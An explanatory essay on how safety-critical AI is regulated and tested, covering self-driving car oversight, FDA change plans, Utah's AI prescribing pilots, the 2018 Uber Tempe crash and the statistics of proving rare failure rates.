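American car regulation already relies heavily on correction after release. Since the 1960s, carmakers have certified that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, which cover things like brakes, lights and crash protection. They do not need federal approval to sell a new model. The regulator, NHTSA, tests some vehicles after they go on sale, investigates suspected defects and can order a recall. A robotaxi recall may require only a software update.

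The federal standards specify how well a car must brake, but not how well software must decide when to brake. A company that installs its own driving software in a car that already meets the standards does not have to prove to NHTSA that the software is safe. State governments fill some of the gap; California, for example, requires permits for driverless taxis. In September 2025 the US Department of Transportation announced plans to revise several standards that assume a human driver, including those for gear selectors, windscreen wipers and lights. Those revisions would make it easier to build cars without manual controls, but would not add a test of how well the software drives.

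NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation within five days of the Santa Monica collision. This fast response illustrates the system's appeal, since a regulator can concentrate on faults that have already appeared. But the regulator can only act after someone has been hurt or has narrowly escaped injury.

The regulator also lacks mileage data for driverless cars. Companies have to report certain crashes, but Teoh and colleagues found in July 2026 that no national rule required them to report how far these cars travel. Without the mileage, NHTSA cannot tell whether a company with 20 crashes is doing well or badly. A government that lets companies release first and correct later has little excuse for not collecting it. Reading crash reports one by one, as Teoh and colleagues did, will not work for much longer because the fleets are growing too fast.

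### Approving planned changes

Medical regulators usually want more evidence before a product goes on sale. But if every improvement to an AI tool needs a new application, a hospital may keep using a version with a known fault while the maker waits for permission to fix it.

The US FDA lets a device maker ask for approval of future changes when it applies to sell the device. The maker submits a "predetermined change control plan", which describes each change it expects to make, how it will develop and test the change, and what could go wrong. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can release those changes without a new application, provided it keeps to the plan.

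Suppose the maker of a tool that finds brain bleeds expects hospitals to buy a new type of scanner. Its plan might be to retrain the tool on 5,000 images from the new scanner and then test it on 1,000 scans it has never seen, half of them from old scanners. It may release the new version only if the tool still finds at least 95 percent of bleeds on both types. The test includes old scans because retraining may also change how the tool reads those. If the maker later wants the tool to detect strokes as well, it has to go back to the FDA.

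This keeps most of the burden of proof on the maker while shortening the wait for routine corrections. It works less well for changes that nobody predicted, and fixing a fault that appears only in real use is quite likely to require one.

### What Utah's prescribing pilot could detect

In October 2026, Utah began a staged pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health writes new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The AI may choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) reports that a physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For patients 101 to 500, physicians review the AI's decisions afterwards, and from then on they check a weekly sample.

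How much could each stage reveal? If the AI makes a serious mistake in a proportion *p* of cases, and the mistakes are independent, the probability that *n* cases include at least one is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

This reaches 95 percent when *p* is about 3 divided by *n*. The table assumes one prescription per patient and a physician who recognises every mistake. The weekly sample size in the last row is invented, and Utah's may be different.

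| Stage | Cases reviewed | Error rate with a 95% chance of appearing at least once | Does the review protect that patient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | 100 | 3% | Yes, the physician can stop the prescription |
| Up to the 500th patient | 500 in total | 0.6% | No, the patient already has it |
| Weekly sample, if it covers 20 of 200 prescriptions | 20 a week | 1% after 15 weeks, or 0.1% after almost three years | No |

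A clean record for the first 100 patients is therefore compatible with an error rate of nearly 3 percent, and justifies little more than moving to the next stage. In the last stage, if physicians check a tenth of the prescriptions, the AI will on average make about 30 serious mistakes before there is a 95 percent chance that they have seen one. This is true however rare the mistakes are, because rarer mistakes just take longer to accumulate. Thirty mistakes may be tolerable if they cause irritated faces, but not if they cause deaths.

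Mistakes that affect a small group are even harder to find. Some acne creams, for example, are unsuitable during pregnancy. If 2 percent of patients are pregnant, there is a 13 percent chance that none of the first 100 patients is pregnant, in which case the physician could not discover that the AI handles pregnancy badly. The state could test the AI on invented pregnant patients before the launch and have physicians check every real one, instead of relying on a random sample.

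Utah has tried this approach before, with an AI from Doctronic that renews existing prescriptions. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes human review of the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, physicians check the first 250 renewals in each drug class, then about 10 percent at random. By either account, Doctronic gets more scrutiny than Nolla, although choosing a new treatment seems harder than renewing one a doctor has already chosen. The extra scrutiny may still be sensible, because Doctronic renews drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure and depression, where a mistake can do much more damage than the wrong cream.

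Nolla Health says it treated more than 50,000 patients in Norway in six months. Good records from that many patients could reveal errors far too rare for the Utah reviews to catch, but only if the Norwegian service used the same AI and the company published how often the treatment was wrong.

### What the UK's National Commission recommended

In September 2026 a commission set up by the MHRA proposed making staged release a normal part of British medical regulation. *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares the idea to a learner driver's L-plates. Selected hospitals would use a new model under close supervision, and the maker would get full authorisation only after the model had performed well there.

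The Commission wants to keep checks before use. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports the Commission's concern that the makers of many AI products place them in the lowest risk class themselves, and that some of these products may need outside scrutiny before use. The hospitals in the first stage would also have to show that they are ready. But the Commission thinks assessing every change to a product before sale will become impractical, and wants the MHRA to authorise planned changes in advance, much as the FDA does.

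Makers would monitor their products continuously after release and report more regularly on how well they work. The public could look up a device's safety record, including any harmful incidents. The MHRA would also get stronger powers, including the power to issue fines. The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, according to MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026), but it still has to turn them into working rules.

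Medical device monitoring does not cover some tools that listen to a consultation and write up the notes, because they do not count as medical devices. Taylor (2026), in *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI*, reports that England's health safety investigators have opened an inquiry into such tools in hospitals because their use is spreading faster than understanding of the risks.

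### The public did not agree to take part

When a company learns from use, some people will be hurt while it learns. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, calls the Doctronic pilot an experiment and urges caution. In medical research, an ethics committee reviews an experiment before it starts, and participants normally have to consent. A patient in Utah can at least refuse the AI and see a doctor, but the girl in Santa Monica had no choice about the car on her street, and the company that put it there stood to profit from it. eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%* (2025) reports that a San Francisco supervisor wanted residents to vote on driverless cars.

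Supporters reply that nobody consented to human drivers either. Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state road safety officials, complains in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. A ban would also impose risks without consent, on the people human drivers would hit instead. If the taxis do injure fewer people, keeping them off the road would make it more dangerous, including for pedestrians who object to sharing it with them.

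The reply is convincing for a system with a record like Waymo's, but much weaker for a system's first months on the road, when nobody yet knows whether it is safer than the drivers it replaces. At that point the company has to show by other means, such as tests, supervised trials and a safety case, that the risk is no worse than usual. Individual consent is impossible on a public street, but a city can still have a say in where the first cars go, and the company can agree beforehand to publish its results, compensate anyone it injures and stop if the results are bad. In medicine there is less excuse for leaving people out of the decision. The HRA, which oversees health research in England, wants clearer rules on when using AI counts as research, because that determines which of these protections a patient gets (HRA, 2026).

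## The case that the organisation is the source of danger

Safety cases, human oversight and staged releases all depend on an organisation to carry them out. Someone has to write down the doubts that might invalidate the safety case, give the radiologist enough time and act on early crash reports. Supporters of organisational reform think serious accidents usually begin with weak control across a whole company and the bodies that regulate it. If the company only fixes the model or dismisses the person nearest the accident, the weakness remains and can cause a different accident later.

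The view comes from system safety, a branch of engineering that has studied accidents in automated systems for decades. Nancy Leveson, one of its pioneers, set out the theory in her book *Engineering a Safer World*. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies it to AI.

### Safety as a problem of control

Leveson treats safety as a property of the whole system, including its staff, managers and regulators. Her method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, starts from the harm and works backwards. A company that tests driverless cars on public roads might use it, for example.

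1. Name the states the system must never be in, such as a car heading for a person with nobody and nothing ready to brake. Leveson assumes the worst conditions outside the system, so the company can't count on the person jumping clear.
2. Turn each of these into a constraint. Here, something must always be able to brake for a person in the road.
3. Draw the control structure, which shows who gives instructions to whom and what information comes back. A regulator sets conditions for the company, managers set rules for the operators in the cars, and each operator supervises the software.
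4. Ask how each instruction could go wrong. It could be unsafe, missing, badly timed, or in force for too long or too short a time.
5. Find out why. Any controller, human or machine, needs a goal, a way to act, a way to observe the result and a good enough understanding of the process it controls.

The last step applies to a manager as much as to a computer. A manager who must keep operators attentive needs the power to retrain or remove them, a way to see what they do in the car, and a realistic idea of how attention fades during a dull shift. Dobbe finds similar gaps in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, where the process took no account of how a false accusation would affect a family.

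Dobbe draws seven lessons from Leveson's book. These four are the most useful here.

- High reliability does not make a system safe. Every part can work as its designers intended and the design can still lead to an accident. Leveson traces nearly all serious software accidents over two decades to flawed requirements, not coding errors.
- Operator error is a product of the operator's environment. An organisation can reduce it by providing a second way to prevent harm, giving people time to act in small steps, and making mistakes visible while they are still reversible.
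- Systems drift towards higher risk, especially under pressure to cut costs. The drift is predictable, so an organisation can watch for early signs of it.
- Blame is the enemy of safety. An inquiry that looks for a culprit tends to stop when it finds one, and people who fear blame keep quiet about problems.

Leveson also doubts that probabilities are the best way to understand risk. This lesson is easier to dispute, because aviation has used probabilities for decades with good results. Her doubt is more persuasive for learned components, whose failure rates engineers often cannot estimate.

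### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. The fullest account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber had added its own driving software to the car, a Volvo SUV, and an employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if needed. The woman was pushing a bicycle across a wide road with street lights, away from any marked crossing, and the car was approaching at about 44 mph (71 km/h).

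| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | The software reclassifies her as an unknown object and treats her as stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle, and soon predicts that it will travel along the next lane |
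| 1.5 | She is an unknown object again, now partly in the car's lane, and the software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | She is a bicycle directly in the car's path, and it is too late to steer around her. The software recognises an emergency and holds back its braking for one second |
| 0.2 | A warning sounds, and the software plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator turns the steering wheel |
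| 0 | The car hits her at 39 mph (63 km/h) |

Each time the software changed its classification of the pedestrian, it discarded its record of where she had been. Direction of movement can't be determined from a single position, so the software repeatedly treated her as stationary. It also wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a marked crossing.

Uber had limited how hard and how suddenly the software could brake. If an emergency required more than these limits allowed, the software waited one second without warning the operator, because Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. After that second, it would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision, not merely to make an unavoidable one less severe.

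Suppose the car had started braking, up to Uber's limit, as soon as the software recognised the emergency. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that it would still have hit the pedestrian at more than 30 mph with the slow build-up of braking that Uber allowed at the time, compared with a little over 20 mph with the faster build-up it allowed after the crash. So the slow build-up was part of the problem, as well as the rule against braking to soften a crash.

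The Volvo's own emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its system switched on. The car missed the woman in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These results are probably optimistic, since the simulation assumed perfect sensors and the real car was travelling at about the highest speed the system could handle. But when Thatcham Research, a British test centre, repeated the scene on a track with a dummy, the same model of Volvo either stopped in time or slowed substantially.

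That left the operator to brake. Her phone account was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she spent about a third of the driving time looking down towards the phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start braking.

Until the previous autumn, Uber had put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record how the software behaved. After a new tablet made recording easier, Uber gave both jobs to one person, which also let it run more cars with the same staff. A camera filmed each operator, but supervisors rarely watched the video unless someone reported a problem. Even so, in the 11 months to February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules and dismissed nine. Investigators found no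 sign that anyone had checked this operator's video, although she had driven the route 73 times. Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department and no formal safety plan. The head of operations, who had no background in safety management, also served as safety manager.

Nobody outside the company had checked these arrangements. Arizona did not ask companies to apply before testing cars with an operator inside. At the federal level, NHTSA invited companies to submit reports on their own safety but did not require or evaluate them. By November 2019 it had received 16 reports, while more than 60 companies held permits to test in California alone.

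### Which failures were ethical

The table sorts these facts by level. The judgements in the last column depend on whether responsible people knew of the danger or should have looked for it. They are not the NTSB's, because the NTSB does not assign blame.

| Level | What went wrong | Ethical failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Software | The classification kept changing | No. Developers expect experimental software to make mistakes |
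| Software | The design did not anticipate people crossing away from a marked crossing | Yes, by Uber. It trained its operators to expect such people |
| Software | The car would not brake hard just to soften a crash | Arguable. False alarms are dangerous too, but the operator got no warning during the one-second wait |
| Operator | She watched her phone instead of the road | Yes. She knew the rule |
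| Company | It switched off Volvo's emergency braking without fully replacing it | Yes. The technical conflict was real, but Uber solved it within nine months of the crash |
| Company | It removed the second operator and rarely checked the first | Yes. This is the clearest case, because Uber had already caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules |
| State | Arizona had no approval process for these tests | Yes. It let companies test on public roads without asking how they would protect the public, and had changed nothing 20 months after the crash |
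| Federal agency | NHTSA did not require or evaluate safety reports | Probably. Standards for driving software were hard to write, but NHTSA could at least have assessed the reports |

Uber's decisions may have seemed reasonable one at a time, because each left some other safeguard in place. To illustrate the combined effect with invented numbers, suppose the driving software mishandles one dangerous situation in ten, Volvo's braking fails to prevent one in ten of the resulting crashes, the operator misses one in ten of those that remain, and a second operator misses half of the rest. With all four safeguards, one dangerous situation in 2,000 ends in a crash. Switching off Volvo's braking raises the risk to one in 200, and removing the second operator raises it to one in 100. If the remaining operator, now alone and unsupervised, misses four in ten instead of one, the risk rises to one in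 25. Together, the three changes make a crash 80 times as likely, although none of them raises the risk more than tenfold by itself.

News coverage focused on why the software failed to recognise a pedestrian. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2020) argue that everyone should have expected an experimental car to fail, so the important question is why the safeguards around it were so weak. They overstate their case by reporting that the NTSB named Uber's inadequate safety culture as the official cause. The NTSB gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the "probable cause". It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to the company's safety culture. The other contributing factors it listed were the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs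 and Arizona's insufficient oversight.

### Who took the blame

Uber suspended the operator, then laid her off when it closed its Tempe operation in May 2018. Arizona prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for charging the company. They later charged the operator with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Uber stopped all its road tests the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test there a week later. By December 2018 Uber was testing again in Pittsburgh, on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph.

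The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which the person nearest an accident takes the blame, which protects the machine and the organisation behind it. This is unfair to the person and lets the organisation carry on as before.

The idea only partly fits Tempe. Elish was mainly concerned with people who had little control over what went wrong, whereas this operator could have prevented the crash by looking up. She was partly responsible, but that does not reduce Uber's responsibility, because the managers who left her alone and unchecked had good evidence that operators in her position used their phones. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a statement attached to the report that "automation complacency" explained both the operator's inattention and Uber's decision to remove the second operator when the tests seemed to be going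 well.

### What an organisation would have to do

Supporters of this view want companies to run a safety management system, a set of routines for finding and controlling risks. The version the FAA promotes has four parts, and Uber was weak in all of them.

- Safety policy sets out who is responsible for what. Uber had rules for operators but no overall plan.
- Risk management looks for hazards and decides how to control them. Nobody at Uber seems to have weighed the loss of the second operator against the other safeguards that the company had already removed.
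- Safety assurance checks whether the controls work. Uber had the cameras for this and seldom used them.
- Safety promotion covers training and communication. Uber put its phone rules in a general booklet and did not ask operators to sign them separately.

After the crash, Uber set up a safety department under an experienced manager and made it independent of the teams that developed and tested the cars, so the people who wanted more test miles no longer controlled the safety checks. The company expected the full system to take four to five years to build.

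Staff also need to be able to object safely. Uber introduced "concern reporting", which lets any employee ask for a halt to testing. Dobbe notes that people often avoid such systems because the systems are confusing, nothing happens after a report, or they fear the report will be used against them or a colleague. Before the crash, Uber had encouraged operators to report one another, but using a phone at the wheel was a dismissal offence. Fear of getting a colleague dismissed could be one reason why nobody reported this operator.

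The safety researcher Sidney Dekker proposes a "just culture", in which people can admit problems without expecting automatic punishment. An organisation decides in advance who will judge a risky act, includes people who understand the work, allows appeals and keeps the process separate from performance reviews. A fair panel would probably still have treated streaming television at the wheel as misconduct, but it might also have asked why 18 other operators had broken the same rules. Managers also have to act on the problems people report. At the Dutch tax authority, managers received Sandra Palmen's warning but did not follow it.

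Independent investigation matters because a company is unlikely to look far beyond its own staff for causes. The NTSB criticised Arizona and NHTSA, another federal agency, as well as Uber. US law also bars anyone suing over an accident from using the NTSB's report as evidence, which should make companies and witnesses more willing to talk. But the NTSB cannot compel anyone to act on its findings. It could only ask NHTSA to make safety reports compulsory and evaluate them, and Arizona to have experts review each company's plans before allowing tests.

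### Named accountability in finance

This view also requires a named senior person to answer for the system's safety. Financial regulation has the most developed version of this requirement. Under Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, particular executives are responsible for particular parts of a bank's or insurer's business, and regulators can take action against them personally.

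Financial firms increasingly use AI for decisions too numerous for people to approve one by one. In February 2026, firms told the Bank of England that keeping a person in the loop was breaking down as they used more AI (Jakubowski, 2026, *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales*). In May, executives from the Bank and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, suggested that overall accountability mattered more (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*). This view is easy to defend because an executive can still limit what the AI may decide, pay for monitoring and answer for the results.

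The regulators still support human oversight, though. The FSB lists it among 12 draft practices for financial firms, along with governance and accountability. The law firm Freshfields says the draft describes six forms of oversight, including approval of every decision and intervention only in exceptional cases. In October the FSB called for clear, risk-based rules on when AI agents must ask for a person's approval, according to Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026).

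Naming an accountable person is easier than telling that person what to do. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that a parliamentary committee wanted Britain's Financial Conduct Authority to explain, by the end of 2026, how much assurance senior managers need before they rely on AI. The regulator's *AI in financial services* (2026), published in October, gives examples of good and poor practice, but BCLP lawyer David Rundle (2026) complains that they do little to clarify what the regulator expects. Uber's head of operations was responsible for safety but lacked the experience to manage it, which shows the danger of naming someone and doing nothing more.

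Finance is also an imperfect model for cars and hospitals. A bank can often compensate a customer for a bad decision, but nobody could compensate the woman killed in Tempe. Accountability therefore has to change what executives do before an accident, and a distant threat of punishment may not do that if they think an accident is unlikely.

### Can anyone measure a safety culture?

Critics object that culture is too vague to regulate. The NTSB defines a safety culture as the values, perceptions, attitudes and competencies that shape an organisation's approach to safety, and an inspector cannot see most of these. Investigators who arrive after a death also know the outcome already. They can find neglected rules in almost any company, so they may end up attributing a "poor safety culture" to any company that has an accident.

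Uber's record before the crash lends this objection some support. Its cars were in 37 crashes and other incidents in about 18 months of automated driving, but in 33 of them another vehicle hit the Uber car. A regulator with only these figures would have had little reason to worry. The 737 MAX showed that a strong reputation can also mislead, since Boeing worked in an industry famous for its safety culture.

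Supporters reply that regulators can inspect practices without measuring attitudes. In early 2018, an inspector could have asked Uber how many hours of operator video its supervisors had watched that month, what other duties its safety manager had, and why one operator was now enough. The inspector could also have checked whether Uber followed its own rules. Its policy required drug tests before employment, at random and after a crash, but the Tempe operator had never taken one, and her supervisor did not ask for one even after the fatal crash. Drugs played no known part in her driving, but the missing tests are good evidence that Uber did not enforce its safety rules, and an inspector could have found this before the crash.

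Companies can manipulate such measures, especially if a regulator reduces them to a single number. California requires companies to report how often their software hands control back to the operator or the operator takes over. Critics point out that a company can improve this figure by making the software slower to hand over control, which may be more dangerous. Inspectors can make such manipulation harder by asking to see the videos rather than a total.

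Pennsylvania shows how a regulator can enforce at least part of this. After the Tempe crash, it asked companies to explain how they would train operators and keep them attentive. Above 25 mph, they also had to use a second operator or give a single operator extra training. All six companies that applied had to supply more information before they got a permit. The scheme was voluntary, and the NTSB found no thorough study of whether state rules like these make testing safer. But under such rules, Uber would at least have had to justify using a single operator at 45 mph.

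Another objection is that better software would have prevented the crash without any reform of the company. When Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018, the simulated car recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The NTSB did not run this test itself, but the result is plausible because the new version kept track of an object's past positions and allowed for people crossing the road outside marked crossings.

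Supporters of organisational reform can accept all this and ask why Uber didn't make these changes earlier. Its operators regularly met people crossing in the middle of the road, and its instructors used moving dummies to train them for it. Uber knew about the hazard but had no one whose main job was to ask whether the software could cope. Still, it corrected the software in months, while it expected its safety management system to take years to complete. A company that finds a dangerous fault should correct it or stop the tests at once, whatever the state of its culture.

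## Can tests show that an AI system is safe enough before it is used?

Whether tests can show that an AI system is safe enough depends mainly on how rare its failures have to be. If tests can show this, a regulator can approve the system and rely on that approval. Otherwise, the system needs additional safeguards, such as a person who can intervene, a slow and closely monitored release, or a company that searches for its own mistakes.

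### How much testing a rare failure needs

The formula used for Utah's prescribing pilot also shows how long a test must be. To be 95 percent confident that a system's failure rate is below *p*, a tester needs *n* independent trials without a failure, where *n* is so large that a system failing at rate *p* would get through them all only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *n* ≈ 3 ÷ *p*

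The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For failures that kill, *n* becomes enormous.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the rule to American roads, where 1.09 people died per 100 million miles in 2013. Driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that they are no more deadly, which would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 mph. Waymo took until mid-2026 to drive about that far without a human at the wheel, and it drove those miles in public service.

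A car as deadly as human drivers would have only a 5 percent chance of a clean run of this length. That doesn't mean a car with a clean run is 95 percent likely to be safe. The test is also hard for good cars to pass, as a short calculation shows.

| True death rate of the car | Chance of no deaths in 275 million miles |
|---|---|
| Same as human drivers | 5% |
| Half as high | 22% |
| A tenth as high | 74% |
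| A hundredth as high | 97% |

A car twice as safe as human drivers would therefore probably fail. A regulator could allow some deaths and lengthen the test, but Kalra and Paddock calculate that a car 20 percent safer than human drivers would need to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80 percent chance of proving it, which would take the same 100 cars about 500 years.

Injuries are much easier to test for than deaths. Police reports record about 70 times as many injuries as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a self-driving car injures people no more often than human drivers do. A company can therefore learn a lot about injuries before a full release, but very little about deaths.

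Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, an exchange on an engineers' mailing list, objects that the choice of 100 cars makes the problem look worse than it is. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day on 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years instead of 400 years. The arithmetic is right, and the fleet would cover the 275 million miles in less than six months. But putting 100,000 driverless cars on public roads would be a mass release. A human supervisor in each car would make the test safer, but the results would reflect the car and the supervisor together.

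Even large fleets don't help much in testing against aviation's limit for catastrophic failures, which is one in a billion hours. By the same rule, a tester needs 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years for a single unit. In a NASA study, *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli (1991) considered a system ten times more reliable than this limit requires. They found that with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years to appear on average.

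### What an update does to the evidence

The rule assumes that the software does not change during or after the test, and that the test conditions match those in service. Lorenzo Strigini, whose message Jones was answering, accepts that these assumptions are normally wrong. He still finds the calculation useful, because many safety claims would go beyond the evidence even if the assumptions were true.

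*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that test miles support a claim only about the software version that drove them, so every new version needs some road testing. Under this strict rule, a company that updates its cars every few weeks would never collect 275 million miles on one version. But years of safe driving still provide some evidence of safety after a small correction to the windscreen wipers.

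*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) offers a way to give some weight to old evidence. The method starts with what engineers have reason to believe before the road test. Suppose they are 90 percent confident that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers, perhaps because simple, well-tested safety systems back up the AI. For the other 10 percent, the method assumes the worst case, in which the car falls just short of the required standard and testing is therefore unlikely to reveal the problem.

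Engineers who start out 90 percent confident that the car is safe enough put the odds at 9 to 1. To be 95 percent confident, they need odds of 19 to 1, which is roughly double, and 69 million miles without a death is enough to get there. Engineers who start out only 10 percent confident put the odds at 1 to 9, so they need many more miles without a death to reach 19 to 1.

| Situation | Miles without a death |
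|---|---|
| Simple rule, ignoring earlier evidence | 275 million |
| 90% confident beforehand that the car is 100 times safer | 69 million |
| 10% confident beforehand | 476 million |
| Update after 69 million miles, 99% sure the new version is no worse | 19 million more |
| Update after 69 million miles, 80% sure the new version is no worse | 170 million more |

The last figure is counterintuitive because the updated car needs more testing than the original did. Zhao and colleagues explain that the original had strong evidence from its design, whereas the case for the new version rests only on a belief that it is probably no worse. At 4 million miles a week, a pace Waymo has reported, a fleet would need almost five weeks to drive 19 million miles and about ten months to drive 170 million. A company can therefore update its cars often and still provide this kind of proof only if it has excellent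 reasons to trust each update.

Evidence of safety also counts for less when a system's surroundings change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a car that has driven safely through a city's winter and will now drive there in summer, when difficult situations are rarer. They assume 90 percent confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter. Even then, 1,000 failure-free winter situations can replace only about 120 failure-free summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less. Counting part of the old evidence is still better than the common "all-or-nothing" practice of counting all or none of it.

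Reducing a program's failure rate to a very low level by testing it and fixing bugs can take decades. Butler and Finelli projected future improvement using data from six experimental programs whose failure rates fell as programmers removed bugs. Each remaining bug caused failures less often than the one before. They estimated that even with tests running 1,000 times faster than real use, finding the last bug that had to be removed to reach one failure in a billion hours would have taken between 19 and 66 years.

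### What can stand in for more miles

A simulator can cover distances that no fleet could. By 2020 Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles, compared with about 20 million on real roads. But Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, point out that once long tests become easy to run, the main doubt is whether the test equipment can be trusted. The simulated world has to be realistic, and the program that marks the results has to recognise failures. A simulator in which every pedestrian used a marked crossing would have missed a fatal weakness in Uber's Tempe software, however many miles it ran. Companies rely on simulation most for rare and dangerous situations, where they have the least real data to check it against.

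Scenario tests save time by skipping the uneventful miles. If a child runs out from behind a parked car once in every million miles (an invented figure), 3,000 staged incidents on a test track cover as many of these events as 3 billion miles of ordinary driving. The tester still has to know which situations to stage and how common each one is. On public streets, the list of situations is never complete, because new kinds of vehicles and objects keep appearing. The National Academies add that software often can't detect that an object is new, since it learned only the features it needed for its training examples. A system can also pass a test for the wrong reason. One model that seemed to distinguish bears from dogs was relying on snow in the background, so it would have done well on any test in which all the bears stood in snow.

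Restricting where a system may operate reduces the number of situations that tests must cover, but only if the system can reliably tell when it is outside those limits. There was doubt about whether the shuttle's rain detector could do this. In medicine, the limits can be hard to notice. A model trained at a university hospital may perform worse for military veterans or people in rural areas, even though the software is the same.

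Backups may be the most powerful substitute for testing if they fail independently, because their probabilities of failure then multiply, but that independence is hard to show. Butler and Finelli describe three programs that separate teams write to the same specification and that vote on an answer every second. Suppose each program is wrong once in a million answers. The chance of a failure in any one hour is about 1 in 100 million if their errors are independent, but could be as high as 1 in 100 if they are not. Separate teams can misread a specification in the same way, and to show that they haven't, a tester would have to measure how often two programs fail together, which is also too rare to measure. A simple guard with different sensors is more plausibly independent, but Bloomfield and Rushby concede that a guard in traffic often needs AI of its own to see other road users.

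The method of Zhao and colleagues needs a starting level of confidence, which comes from evidence about how engineers built the system. Nobody knows how much confidence good practice deserves. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that the industry kept no record of how often a property that engineers had "proved" later turned out to be false, and machine learning has an even shorter record to draw on. Yet the required test distance depends so heavily on the starting confidence that an optimistic engineer could avoid most of the testing without learning anything new about the car. Starting at 80 percent instead of 90 roughly doubles the distance, from 69 million to about 144 million miles, and starting at 95 percent removes the need for any road test.

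Together these methods support much stronger claims than test miles alone, especially if their weaknesses differ. Kalra and Paddock still expected some uncertainty to remain at release. They recommended pilot projects in which developers, insurers, governments and consumers share the liability, and rules that regulators revise on a schedule as evidence arrives. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) uses the name "confidence bootstrapping" for the year-by-year proof that Bloomfield and Rushby also favour. For the rarest failures, tests before use can therefore justify a small release but not a large one.

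### Epic's sepsis model

Many medical AI tools make mistakes often enough that a modest test would reveal them, but hospitals have adopted some of these tools before anyone outside the companies that made them had tested them properly.

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs. It is a leading cause of death in US hospitals. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour of delay in treatment to a 4 percent rise in mortality. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

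Epic reported an accuracy between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis model. This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't, so random guessing would achieve 0.5. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) collected the tests that outside researchers had run. A 2021 test at the University of Michigan covered 38,455 hospital admissions and found an accuracy of only 0.63. For every 1,000 admissions, its results work out as follows.

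| | Model raised an alert | Model raised no alert |
|---|---|---|
| Patient had sepsis | 22 | 44 |
| Patient did not have sepsis | About 160 | About 775 |

The model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and only about one in eight of its alerts was correct. Across three studies with more than 900,000 admissions, Patel and colleagues found an average accuracy of 0.65. Accuracy at individual hospitals ranged from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72, so a good result at one hospital would have been weak evidence about another.

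One likely reason for the gap is that the model used antibiotic orders as a sign of sepsis. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so a prediction could count as correct even if it gave the doctor no new information.

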